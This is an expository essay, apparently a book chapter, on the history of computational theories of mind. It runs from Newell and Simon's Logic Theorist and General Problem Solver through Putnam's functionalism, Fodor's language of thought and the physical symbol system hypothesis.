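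Most experimental psychologists in the United States were then behaviourists. They explained behaviour by learned links between stimuli and responses, and distrusted explanations based on hidden mental processes. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, points out that on this view a person in a completely unfamiliar situation could only act at random, like the cats the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut in puzzle boxes. The Gestalt psychologists in Germany objected that people and animals sometimes find a new solution without trial and error. These psychologists thought the mind restructures the problem, but they could not explain how.

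### A program in place of an equation

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, proposed that explaining a piece of behaviour means giving a program that generates it. They compared such a program to the differential equation for an electrical circuit. An engineer uses the equation to predict what the circuit should do and then checks the circuit, and a psychologist can likewise run the program and check its behaviour against a person's. The computer is then only a means of working out what the theory predicts, and Newell, Shaw and Simon denied that they were comparing relays with nerve cells.

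Supporters of this theory have to assume much less about the brain than McCulloch and Pitts did. Each elementary operation in the program must be one that some known physical device can perform, so that no step relies on an intelligent being inside the head. How the brain performs these operations is a question for neurophysiologists.

Newell, Shaw and Simon built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, without fitting it to data about people, so they looked for resemblances to human thinking afterwards. The first was that it could find proofs at all. Another was that its success depended on which problems it had already solved. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it could use earlier theorems, failed when given only the axioms, and succeeded in fifteen minutes when given the axioms and theorem 2.03 as a hint. Students also do better with a hint, or when easier problems come first.

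Psychologists used "set" to mean a readiness to respond in one way rather than another, and the program had something similar. While it looked for a theorem to use in substitution, it passed over theorems that would have been useful for detachment. It took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with every earlier theorem available, because it explored many dead ends, but only about 15 minutes with just the axioms and theorem 2.16.

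Newell and colleagues also used the program to clear up the dispute over insight. Anyone searching for a solution has to examine the possibilities in some order, and the search is blind trial and error unless that order depends on the structure of the problem. When it does, the searcher can find a solution after very few attempts, and an observer who cannot see those attempts will call it insight. This is probably the best part of the paper, because it gives a definite meaning to a word that the Gestalt psychologists had left vague.

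The rest of the evidence is weak. Newell and colleagues remark that they could hardly have avoided effects of set, since any search must take possibilities in some order. But then a program quite unlike a person would show them too. They also knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes, and replied that nobody had specified any other program for these tasks, apart from exhaustive searches like the British Museum algorithm. Wang soon wrote one. Nobody took his program for a model of a student, so a program's ability to do a task cannot be strong evidence about how people do it.

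By 1971 Simon and Newell, the group's two psychologists, were more cautious. In their article *Human Problem Solving*, which shares its title with their 1972 book, they called the evidence of 1958 "slender". They compared explaining human problem solving to understanding a magic trick. Someone can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat without knowing how it got there. Similarly, a program explains how people solve problems only if it reaches its solutions by the processes they use.

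### Means–ends analysis

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on a program meant to be closer to people, the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They separated the knowledge needed for a particular task from a method that they hoped would work for any task. The user supplies the starting point, the goal, a list of permitted operations, and a table of which operations reduce which kinds of difference. GPS then works like this:

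1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Look up an operation that reduces a difference of that kind.
3. If the operation applies, carry it out. If it does not, set up the subgoal of changing the present state so that it will.
4. Start again with the new state.

A traveller who wants to be in another country uses means–ends analysis when she notices that distance separates her from her goal, that planes reduce distance, and that she must first get to an airport.

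*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a summary of the theory for teachers, gives a short trace from the 1972 book. The task is to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, where ∧ means "and".

| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R ∧ (¬P → Q) | the two halves are in the wrong order | A ∧ B becomes B ∧ A | (¬P → Q) ∧ R |
| (¬P → Q) ∧ R | the left half has → instead of ∨ | A → B becomes ¬A ∨ B | (P ∨ Q) ∧ R |
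| (P ∨ Q) ∧ R | P and Q are in the wrong order | A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A | (Q ∨ P) ∧ R |

GPS makes one false start, on the second line, where it tries a rule that exchanges A ∨ B for ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B) because that rule also changes connectives. But the rule does not apply to an expression with →, and to make it apply GPS would have to change the connective, which is the problem it started with. GPS drops any subgoal that is no easier than the goal it serves, which keeps it from looping.

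### Listening to people solve problems

To compare GPS with people, Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud and recorded what they said. They called the transcript a protocol. Behaviourists distrusted people's reports about their own minds, but Newell and colleagues had argued in 1958 that thinking aloud differs from theorising about one's thoughts. They considered it behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, though what an experimenter can infer from it is a separate question.

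Newell and Simon published their best-known comparison in 1961. An engineering student sat in front of a blackboard with twelve rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and did not know that they were rules of logic. The student had solved only one such problem before. This one was to turn (R → ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) into ¬(¬Q ∧ P). After several false starts, the student found this solution:

1. R → ¬P and ¬R → Q (splitting the expression into its halves)
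2. P → ¬R (reversing the first half)
3. P → Q (chaining line 2 with the second half)
4. ¬P ∨ Q (replacing "implies")
5. ¬(P ∧ ¬Q) (replacing "or")
6. ¬(¬Q ∧ P) (changing the order)

Newell and Simon set the early part of the protocol beside a trace of GPS working on the same problem. The student first thought of dropping half of the expression, but saw that this would lose a letter that the goal contains. GPS tried the same thing and gave it up for the same reason. Both then tried to get rid of the arrows so that another rule would apply, but the student changed both arrows together, while GPS changed one and then the other. The student also decided afterwards that it would have been better to change only the left one. GPS could not reconsider a step in the light of what came later.

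The agreement is impressive for a few minutes of one person's thinking. However, Newell and Simon had used such protocols to develop GPS, so a fair amount of agreement was to be expected, and evidence from one student could not show that other people think this way.

The 1972 book, *Human Problem Solving*, runs to 920 pages, most of them on three tasks: a logic task like the student's, chess, and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. According to Ohlsson, it spends 95 pages on twenty minutes of talk from a single person, who was working on this puzzle:

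DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D is 5

There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining nine digits to the remaining nine letters. Trying one every twelve seconds would take about fifty days, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes. They start with the columns they know most about. The last column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column, O + E gives O again, so E must be 9, because 0 is taken. R is odd, since it comes from L + L + 1, and it is more than 5, since it comes from 5 + G in the first column. As 9 is taken, R is 7. A + A has to end in 9, so A is 4 and the column with the two Ls must carry 1. That makes L 8 and G 1. Only 2, 3 and 6 are left, and they fit if N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2. The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

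Ohlsson describes four stages in Newell and Simon's analysis of such a protocol. They first worked out the person's "problem space", meaning how the person represents the problem and which steps the person considers. Next they translated the protocol, one remark at a time, into a path through this space. They then looked for rules of the form "in this situation, do that" which would produce the path. Finally they checked by computer whether the rules produced it. For the DONALD puzzle, their rules reproduced most but not all of the person's steps. Ohlsson calls the book's analyses the most careful anyone has made of problem solving.

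GPS itself was less successful as a psychological theory. James Greeno studied the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. He found that people made short runs of forward moves and did not build up stacks of subgoals as GPS did. GPS also needed a new table of differences for every kind of task. Psychologists could not assume that people learn the table from experience, because the theory was about problems that are new to the people solving them. Simon and Newell acknowledged in 1971 that means–ends analysis, the centre of their theory for a decade, was only a special case. They kept the more general idea that people search selectively through a problem space.

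### Psychologists adopt the idea

Newell and Simon had presented the Logic Theorist in September 1956, at a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the same meeting, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no device with a fixed number of states can generate exactly the sentences of English, because English allows one "if … then" inside another without limit, and such a device cannot keep count of them. For a similar reason, Kleene's nets cannot check that two cells have fired equally often. The psychologist George Miller spoke on the limits of short-term memory. Miller later called 11 September 1956, the second day of the meeting, the birthday of cognitive science. He had left convinced that experimental psychology, linguistics and computer simulation were parts of a larger whole.

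Miller then wrote *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) with Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They proposed replacing the reflex, the behaviourists' basic unit, with a loop called a TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". Someone hammering a nail tests whether the head sticks up. If it does, she hammers and tests again. When the head is flush, she stops. Hammering is itself made up of smaller loops, in which she tests where the hammer is and lifts it or brings it down. A plan is a hierarchy of such loops, and it controls the order of a person's actions as a program controls the order of a computer's.

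Miller, Galanter and Pribram's loop is the feedback loop of cybernetics, but they took from programming the idea that an operation in one loop can itself be a loop. They made few predictions precise enough to test and did not write programs for most of their examples.

Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) gave the new subject its name. Neisser compared the psychologist to someone trying to find out how a computer has been programmed, who need not care whether its memory consists of magnetic cores. Yet he doubted that the programs of his day were good models of people, because they pursued one goal without distraction or emotion, whereas people usually have several motives at once. Simon and Newell answered a related argument, that people must do many things in parallel because they can be distracted. They pointed out that one can design a distractible system that does one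 thing at a time. This is a good answer, but it shows only that such a design is possible. Neisser's book did much to spread the comparison with computers, which psychologists could accept without writing any programs.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave logic a larger place in thinking than any of these writers did. In a book with Bärbel Inhelder, published in English in 1958, he held that adult "reasoning is nothing more than the propositional calculus itself". A claim about two statements allows or excludes each of the four combinations of true and false, so there are sixteen possible claims. Piaget thought that adolescents become able to consider all sixteen as a single system, while younger children deal with particular cases.

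Inhelder and Piaget's evidence came from experiments such as one in which children had to find out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. Younger children changed the weight and the length of the string together and drew the wrong conclusion, while adolescents changed one thing at a time. This shows a change in how children investigate, but a person can learn to vary one thing at a time without mastering the propositional calculus. Piaget also described the structure that an adult's thinking is supposed to have, but not the order of its steps. A person who thinks like the Logic Theorist can miss a simple proof because the search went the wrong way. Piaget's theory included no search, which made it harder to explain why intelligent adults commit fallacies.

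### Where the idea came from

Within about fifteen years, many psychologists had come to treat programs as theories. A 2015 article in *Theory & Psychology* argued that English-speaking cognitive science derives partly from logic. Its evidence is dates, personal connections (Wiener had studied with both Russell and Hilbert, and the Logic Theorist's theorems came from *Principia*), and shared ideas such as rules that apply to uninterpreted symbols. The dates prove little, since many things came before cognitive science. The idea of a formal system was certainly indispensable to the Logic Theorist. But Newell and Simon had first considered chess and geometry, and Ohlsson observes that logic is about which conclusions follow, not about what to do when one is stuck. Newell and colleagues named Otto Selz and Adriaan de Groot as their closest predecessors for that part of their theory. De Groot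 had studied how chess players choose a move and described their thinking as a series of operations in which the outcome of each determines the next.

Building machines to test a theory of the mind is also older than the computer. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) traces the practice to the American behaviourist Clark Hull. In 1929 Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced a device that imitated Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal that had come with food. One button stood for food and lit a lamp. A second button stood for the signal and at first did nothing. Pressing the second button and then the first heated a liquid in a tube, which made the mercury in the tube rise and close a circuit. After that, the second button alone lit the lamp.

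Douglas Ellson built a pendulum that swung towards one of three electromagnets, whose strengths changed with success and failure. He published a table of its choices to compare with those Hull had predicted for an imaginary animal. Cordeschi thinks this may be the first detailed match of its kind. By 1935 Thomas Ross was proposing to build machines on the principles of rival psychological theories and compare their behaviour with that of intelligent creatures. He wanted to imitate the brain's functions, not its structure, which is very close to what Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed in 1958. The main novelty of their work was that the machine stored symbols and a program, whereas Hull's machines had only connections that grew stronger or weaker.

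The philosopher Stuart Shanker also stresses the debt to behaviourism. He argues that Turing and the founders of AI adopted the behaviourists' idea of a continuous scale from reflexes to thinking, on which intelligence is made up of steps that require no intelligence. Simon and Newell partly agree, since they compare their condition-action rules with the link between a stimulus and a response. But their theory also relies on stored plans and goals, which many behaviourists refused to accept.

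Behaviourism also faced problems unrelated to computers. The textbook *Cognitive Science* begins with a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik. One group of rats found food each time they got through a maze, and learned it quickly. A second group never found food, and wandered. A third group found none for ten days, and when the food appeared they learned the maze much faster than the first group had. They must have learned its layout without reward, which standard behaviourism did not allow. The textbook describes psychology, linguistics and mathematical logic as developing in parallel and largely independently, until people saw how to combine them. The 1956 symposium fits this account better than any that traces cognitive science to a single subject.

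The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offers a different kind of explanation, that scientists tend to turn their tools into theories. Psychologists first used statistics to analyse their data and then proposed that the mind is a statistician. He and Daniel Goldstein argue that psychologists likewise came to see the mind as a computer after computers had become familiar in their laboratories. The history supports Gigerenzer, though Newell and colleagues would have disagreed, since they wrote that such programs could exist even if computers never had, which is true in principle. In the early 1950s Newell was studying air-defence crews at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He and Shaw used a calculating machine to print imitation radar maps for the crews, which helped persuade Simon that a machine could handle symbols other than numbers.

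Historians have also looked at the politics and money behind the work. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson and colleagues describe a Cold War ideal of rationality as rules that anyone, or any machine, could follow. RAND was one of the centres of this ideal. The Air Force sponsored Waterman and Newell's attempt to have a computer analyse protocols, described in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (1971). Some of the money was civilian, and Simon and Newell thank the National Institute of Mental Health for funding.

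Hunter Crowther-Heyck, Simon's biographer, traces the Logic Theorist's method to Simon's earlier research on organisations. In 1947 Simon had argued that officials cannot consider every option, and that an organisation helps by dividing a large aim into smaller ones. The Logic Theorist similarly divides the task of proving a theorem into smaller tasks. Stephanie Dick adds that the computer also influenced the program, because getting it to run with a small memory forced its designers to decide what a symbol was and how to store it.

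These accounts are mostly compatible. Simon's work on organisations explains the interest in selective search, and RAND explains the early access to a computer. Neither explains why Neisser or Chomsky found the approach attractive, which had more to do with the failure of behaviourism. This history does not settle whether the theory is true.

### Can a program fit a person for the wrong reasons?

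Hull's group ran into the main difficulty with the method as early as 1929. Their device seemed to follow a principle of learning on which any part of a learned combination of signals can later produce the response by itself. After two signal buttons were pressed together and then the food button, either signal alone would light the lamp. But Cordeschi notes that the second signal would have lit the lamp even if it had been left out of the training. The behaviour fitted a different principle of Pavlov's equally well, so the match could not show which principle the device followed.

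Newell and Simon had three answers to this objection. First, they compared more than the results, because very different programs can produce the same proof, but fewer will also produce the same false starts in the same order. Second, their rules excluded processes that people plainly lack, such as very fast arithmetic, and required a program to use the same elementary processes for every task. Third, they took the basic limits from other experiments, which indicated that short-term memory holds about seven symbols and that storing one in long-term memory takes five or ten seconds.

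Simon and Newell's last answer was to look for places where people do something inefficient. The order in which people solve the DONALD puzzle is poor evidence about the mind because the puzzle largely dictates it, and Simon and Newell say that such behaviour reveals more about the task than about the person. Chess is more informative. A program can keep a list of all the positions it has considered and always continue from the most promising one. All the players de Groot studied instead followed one line of moves, went back to the position on the board, and then followed another. Simon and Newell explain this by the limits of short-term memory, since a person cannot hold such a list. A program that plays better by keeping the list is therefore a worse theory of human thinking.

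Ohlsson, who was trained in the method, came to think that fitting a program to one person's every step was overfitting, meaning that the theory followed accidents of the data. When people are asked to work out the order of a stack of coloured blocks from a few clues, some try to picture the whole stack and others eliminate the possible answers one by one. An analyst can describe each person's strategy, but the strategies are too different to average. A single solution might take ten to thirty hours to analyse, and the analysis showed only how one person had solved one problem. By the 1990s hardly anyone used the method in full, although psychologists still often record people thinking aloud and count how often they make each kind of remark.

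Anderson (1993) was more favourable in *Problem Solving and Learning*. He thought that means–ends problem solving could describe human cognition in general, but that the theory had to allow rules to grow stronger with use. Otherwise it could not explain why the same person behaves differently on different occasions or improves with practice.

Another complaint was that the theory doesn't explain how people find a way to represent a problem, because the program already has one. Simon and Newell gave an example in which finding the right representation nearly solves the problem. Suppose 109 people enter a knockout tennis tournament and you want to pair them so that there are as few matches as possible. You could search through an enormous number of arrangements, or you could notice that each match eliminates one player and 108 players have to go, so every arrangement takes exactly 108 matches.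 They admitted that their ideas about how people find such a representation were only "fragmentary and conjectural." But they argued that problem solving involves more than finding one, since otherwise a person who had solved one chess problem would find all the others trivial.

Because people use a variety of strategies, Newell stopped looking for one general strategy. From the early 1970s he looked instead for the fixed machinery that people share, which carries out their different strategies much as one computer runs different programs. Psychologists call this machinery the cognitive architecture, and Ohlsson regrets that the search for it drew researchers away from watching people solve hard problems.

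## The general claim that cognition is computation

Newell and Simon used programs to explain how people prove theorems and solve puzzles, and a psychologist could accept their explanations without any view about what a thought is. In the 1960s philosophers began to defend a more general thesis, computationalism, which holds that cognition is computation. On this view people are computing when they recognise a friend or decide to have lunch, as well as when they do a sum.

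Philosophers wanted to know what a mental state such as a pain or a belief is, and the three usual answers all had serious problems. Dualists held that the mind is not physical, but this made it hard to explain how a decision can move an arm. Philosophical behaviourists held that being in pain is just being disposed to wince, groan and so on. Identity theorists held that pain is a particular state of the brain, just as temperature is the energy of moving molecules. Putnam, who had answered the argument from Gödel's theorem in 1960, came to think that all three were wrong.

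### Putnam's machines

An engineer's blueprint of a Turing machine describes its physical parts, while its table of rules describes states such as Seek and Carry without specifying what they are made of. In 1960 Putnam suggested that mental states are related to brain states as Seek and Carry are related to the hardware. Piccinini (2004) points out in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* that Putnam meant this only as an analogy, to show that the mind–body problem is a verbal puzzle that applies equally to machines. In his 1960 paper, Putnam denied that people are machines. He also thought that the laws by which one mental state leads to the next are not as self-contained as a machine's table.

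By 1967 Putnam had turned the analogy into a hypothesis, now called machine functionalism. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) illustrates the machine version with a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| State | If it gets a nickel | If it gets a dime |
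|---|---|---|
| S1 | go to S2 | release a Coke, stay in S1 |
| S2 | release a Coke, go to S1 | release a Coke and a nickel, go to S1 |

One could loosely call S1 "wanting ten cents" and S2 "wanting five". Each state is defined by its connections to the coins, the Cokes and the other state, so the machine could be built from cogs or transistors. Nobody thinks the machine really wants anything, but machine functionalists claim that real wants are states of this sort in a vastly larger table.

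*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975, reprinted from 1967) applies the idea to pain. Putnam treats an organism as a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine but has senses and muscles instead of a tape, and a table that gives the probability of each next state. To be capable of pain, an organism must have preferences, learn from experience and have sensors that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain when these sensors send it inputs of a kind that it strongly prefers to avoid. Putnam adds that no part of the organism may have this organisation by itself, so a swarm of bees does not count as one creature in pain.

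Putnam's main argument against the identity theory is that the same mental state can occur in very different bodies, which philosophers call multiple realisation. An identity theorist has to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in the brain of every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam admits that such a state might exist, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are remarkably alike. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, which Putnam thought overwhelmingly likely. An identity theorist could define hunger as "either the mammal's state or the octopus's state", but Putnam dismissed this as an ad hoc way to save the theory.

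He thought it much more likely that hungry animals share a functional organisation, because people call an animal thirsty, for example, only if it tries to drink and stops when it has had enough. Animals do share an organisation if it is described roughly. But an octopus's complete table is surely very different from a human being's, so if hunger is a state in a complete table, the two animals do not share it either. The argument works only if one can describe hunger in enough detail to make it a real psychological state, but not in so much that only one species has it.

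Multiple realisation does not by itself support computationalism either. Jerry Fodor, Putnam's student, used the example of an engine's valve lifter. Anything that lifts the valves is a valve lifter, whether it is a camshaft or some other device, but a valve lifter does not compute anything. One therefore needs a separate reason to think that the roles of mental states are computational. Piccinini argues that philosophers overlooked this because they assumed that explaining a mind by the functions of its parts amounts to describing a computation, and that anything can be described as computing. Putnam himself remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton "under some Description", so his claim that organisms are such automata was empty.

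### An alternative to dualism and behaviourism

Behaviourists could not define mental states one at a time. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows what it is and is not trying to lose weight, so a definition of her desire has to mention her other mental states. Putnam also imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but are disposed to behave exactly as if they did not. Functionalists treat wants and beliefs as real causes of behaviour and can define them together, as the table defines S1 and S2.

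Functionalists could also explain how the mind moves the body, because in any actual person some physical state plays the role of the decision. But they did not refute dualism. Putnam pointed out that a body and a soul together could be a probabilistic automaton. In his *Scientific American* article *The Mind-Body Problem* (1981), Fodor allowed that disembodied spirits might have thoughts. Functionalism made the soul unnecessary, which was enough for most scientists.

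Functionalism is less convincing about feelings than about beliefs. Block offers a deliberately silly theory in which pinpricks cause pain, pain causes loud noises and worry, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The theory defines pain by these causes and effects, and the definition needs no mental words, because "worry" can be replaced with "some other state". But it is easy to imagine something that has a state with these causes and effects and feels nothing. Block thinks a better theory, with more causes and effects, would have the same weakness.

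### Sentences in the head

Fodor and Block found another problem with machine functionalism in 1972. A person can think about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by time and memory. A probabilistic automaton has a finite number of states, so it cannot have a separate state for each possible thought. A list of separate states also does not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a point Fodor later used against neural networks.

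Turing's machines suggest a solution, because a machine with a few states can write endlessly many strings on its tape. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that thoughts are like these strings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he was reviving a medieval idea that William of Ockham had worked out in about 1323. On this view, people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. To believe that whales are mammals is to have a certain relation to a Mentalese sentence with that meaning, which philosophers describe as having the sentence in one's "belief box". Wanting whales to be mammals would put the same sentence in the "desire box". Mary walks to the refrigerator because her belief box contains a sentence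 meaning that there is orange juice there, and her desire box contains a sentence meaning that she drinks some.

This is the classical view, on which thinking is rule-governed manipulation of structured, language-like symbols. It relies on a discovery from logic, that rules which respond only to the form of symbols can still preserve truth. Suppose that a machine has the first three of these lines in its memory:

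1. ALL 17 ARE 42
2. ALL 42 ARE 58
3. 9 IS 17
4. 9 IS 42 (from lines 1 and 3)
5. 9 IS 58 (from lines 2 and 4)

The machine has one rule. If it finds a line of the form "ALL a ARE b" and another of the form "c IS a", it adds the line "c IS b". The number 17 comes after IS in line 3 and after ALL in line 1, so it adds line 4. It then adds line 5 in the same way, because 42 comes after IS in line 4 and after ALL in line 2. To do this, it only has to tell whether two numerals have the same shape.

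If 9 stands for Moby Dick, 17 for whales, 42 for mammals and 58 for animals that breathe air, the machine has worked out that Moby Dick breathes air. A whale-hunting robot that used these lines would wait for him to surface, as a sailor who understood the words would.

The rule works because "ALL a ARE b" is true only if everything that is an a is also a b, so if c is an a, c must be a b. A person needs the meanings of ALL, ARE and IS to follow this argument, but has to go through it only once to check the rule, and it holds whatever the numerals stand for. After that, the machine can apply the rule without the meanings, and as long as its first three lines are true, it will never add a false one.

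Most rules about form do not preserve truth. A machine could just as easily follow the rule that "ALL a ARE b" and "c IS b" lead to "c IS a". Given that all whales are mammals and that Lassie is a mammal, it would conclude that Lassie is a whale. A programmer who understands the symbols can choose rules that preserve truth, but if people think by following formal rules, then learning or evolution must have selected those rules. Gödel proved in 1929 that truth-preserving formal rules are enough, in first-order logic, to derive everything that follows from a given set of premises.

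The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's slogan for the idea: "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Syntax is the form of the symbols, and semantics is what they stand for. For Fodor, this explained how a physical thing can be rational. The laws of physics move the symbols around, and the symbols are built so that true beliefs lead to other true beliefs. This account does not explain what makes the symbol 17 stand for whales, and John Searle and other critics concentrated on that gap.

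Fodor's main evidence came from the psychology of his day. He argued that the best theories of perception, decision-making and language all treated the mind as computing, and that there is "no computation without representation", since computing requires something to compute with. But mental representations need not be sentences. Tolman found that rats could learn a maze without any reward, and he thought they had something like a map of it. Maps do not combine by logic, because no map is the negation of another. Fodor's supporters can therefore argue that beliefs containing "if" and "or" require sentences, but the evidence about perception and navigation does not show that mental representations must be sentences.

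The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1977 that people have beliefs that correspond to no inner sentence. He had heard the designer of one chess program say that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the rival program's moves, although nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". Fodor replied that his theory covers only thoughts that take part in someone's reasoning. You believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before you read this sentence, but you had no such sentence stored in your mind. A person can also follow a rule without having an inner sentence that states it. This is a reasonable reply, but it means Fodor's theory covers fewer of the beliefs that people ordinarily attribute to one another.

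### Physical symbol systems

Newell and Simon put forward a general thesis of their own in 1975, when they accepted the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed lecture, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built out of them. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. If an expression designates a process, the system can carry the process out, as a computer does when it runs a program.

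Newell and Simon thought their idea of a symbol went beyond the logicians'. Logic had become a game with meaningless tokens, and they traced the missing element, designation, to list processing, a programming technique from 1956. Each item in a list can contain the address of another list, so the program can get from a symbol to what it designates. But an address leads only to other symbols inside the computer, which does not explain how a symbol could designate a whale.

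Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They called this an empirical generalisation, not a theorem. They compared it to the theory that germs cause disease, which helped doctors know what kind of cause to look for even though germs do not cause every disease.

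Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence came from AI. In ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. They admitted that programs for vision, speech and robots were still far behind people. Their evidence that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence came from psychology, where computer models of problem solving and memory had done well. They also argued that their hypothesis had no rival, since neither the behaviourists nor the Gestalt psychologists had shown how their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

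The hypothesis makes a much stronger claim about necessity than about sufficiency. Every general-purpose computer is more or less a physical symbol system, so the sufficiency claim requires only that some program for such a computer be intelligent, even one that simulates a brain cell by cell. The necessity claim covers every possible intelligence, but the evidence for it came from humans, mostly doing tasks suited to symbols. If true, it would also mean that humans are physical symbol systems, which the sufficiency claim does not imply.

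### Four different claims

Writers on both sides have often treated the following claims as one:

1. A computer can simulate cognition.
2. The best explanation of cognition is a computational one.
3. Cognition is computation.
4. Cognition is logical deduction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system, though they do not suppose that it has an endless tape or that one could install new programs on it. This claim goes beyond saying that computers can simulate cognition. Müller (2009) notes in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that a computer can simulate a hurricane, but it does not follow that the hurricane is computing. The best explanation of a hurricane is about heat and moving air. The claim also goes beyond finding computational explanations useful, since an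 economist may usefully treat a firm as a single person with a single aim without believing that it is one.

| Claim | Held by |
|---|---|
| A computer can simulate cognition | McCarthy and colleagues (1955), as a conjecture |
| The best explanation is computational | Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) |
| Cognition is computation | Putnam (1967), Fodor (1975), Newell and Simon (1976) |
| Cognition is logical deduction | Piaget (1958), for adult reasoning |

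Newell and Simon had given up the deduction claim long before 1976, if they ever held it. In their lecture they add a second hypothesis, that a symbol system solves problems by heuristic search, generating and changing expressions until one passes a test. They use it to answer the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Their answer is that you can know how to test for a solution without knowing how to produce one. Chess players can recognise checkmate, for example, although nobody has a method that always leads to it.

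Every step in a heuristic search follows an exact rule, so the search is a computation, but the steps are not deductions. The Logic Theorist produced deductions by a search that was not deductive, since its test for which theorems to skip could be wrong. In chess even the result is not a deduction, because a player chooses a move that looks good and can seldom prove that it is the best. Newell and Simon complained that theorem-proving researchers had resisted heuristics that might miss a proof, and that this resistance had held them back.

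Newell and Simon also thought that the amount a system searches is not a measure of its intelligence. Grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred possible continuations, while programs of the time considered up to a million. A master may instead know about 50,000 patterns of pieces and the moves that suit them. Newell and Simon therefore considered brute-force search an unpromising way to play good chess. They were wrong, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining roughly 200 million positions a second. But Deep Blue did not play as people do, so its victory is not evidence against their account of human players.

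### The best case for computationalism

The Canadian psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave one of the fullest defences of the thesis in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). In one of his examples, a pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be 1. In principle, someone who knew everything about the pedestrian's nerves and muscles could predict the movement of the finger. But people can learn of an accident by seeing it, hearing it or being told about it in any language, and they can call for help by dialling, shouting or sending a child. These events have nothing physical in common, so a purely physical account would miss the pattern that people who learn of an accident tend to call for help. Explaining that pattern requires mentioning what they believe and want.

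Pylyshyn then asked how beliefs can have such effects in a physical body, since the meaning of a belief exerts no physical force. A computer responds to physical codes in ways that make sense given what the codes stand for. Pylyshyn concluded that people work in the same way, and that cognition is literally a kind of computation.

The British neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, added to the case. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio argued that one must study an information-processing system at several levels, including what it computes and why, the method it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the method. Adding one to a number is the same task for a clerk using decimals, a Turing machine using binary and a circuit of relays. Someone who examined each relay without knowing that the circuit adds would not understand the circuit, and by the same argument nobody will understand vision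 just by recording from nerve cells.

Computationalists can also answer the hurricane example. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated adding machine does add, and a simulated proof is a proof. If thinking is more like adding than raining, then a computer that simulates thinking perfectly is thinking. Their opponents, however, dispute that thinking is like adding.

Pylyshyn's example is a very good reason to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and Marr's levels are a good reason to ask what the brain computes. Neither shows that the brain computes on sentences, because a network without sentences can also carry out a method for a task. Supporters of the classical view therefore also relied on the lack of a worked-out alternative, and Fodor called their theory "the only game in town". This argument was fair in 1975 but became much weaker in the 1980s, when connectionists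 began to model learning and perception with networks. Rey (2018) recalls that Fodor himself doubted that a computational theory could account for general reasoning, as opposed to more specialised abilities such as perception.

Putnam abandoned functionalism and argued against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He had already imagined a planet just like Earth except that its lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. A person there could be in the same computational state as a person here and yet be thinking about a different liquid, so the state alone does not determine what the person believes. He also came to think that any ordinary object can be described as carrying out any computation, which would make it trivial to call the brain a computer. Yet in an essay on AI, also published in 1988, he called Turing's model of the mind a great contribution, even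 if it turned out to be wrong or emptier than it seems.

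## Common sense written as axioms

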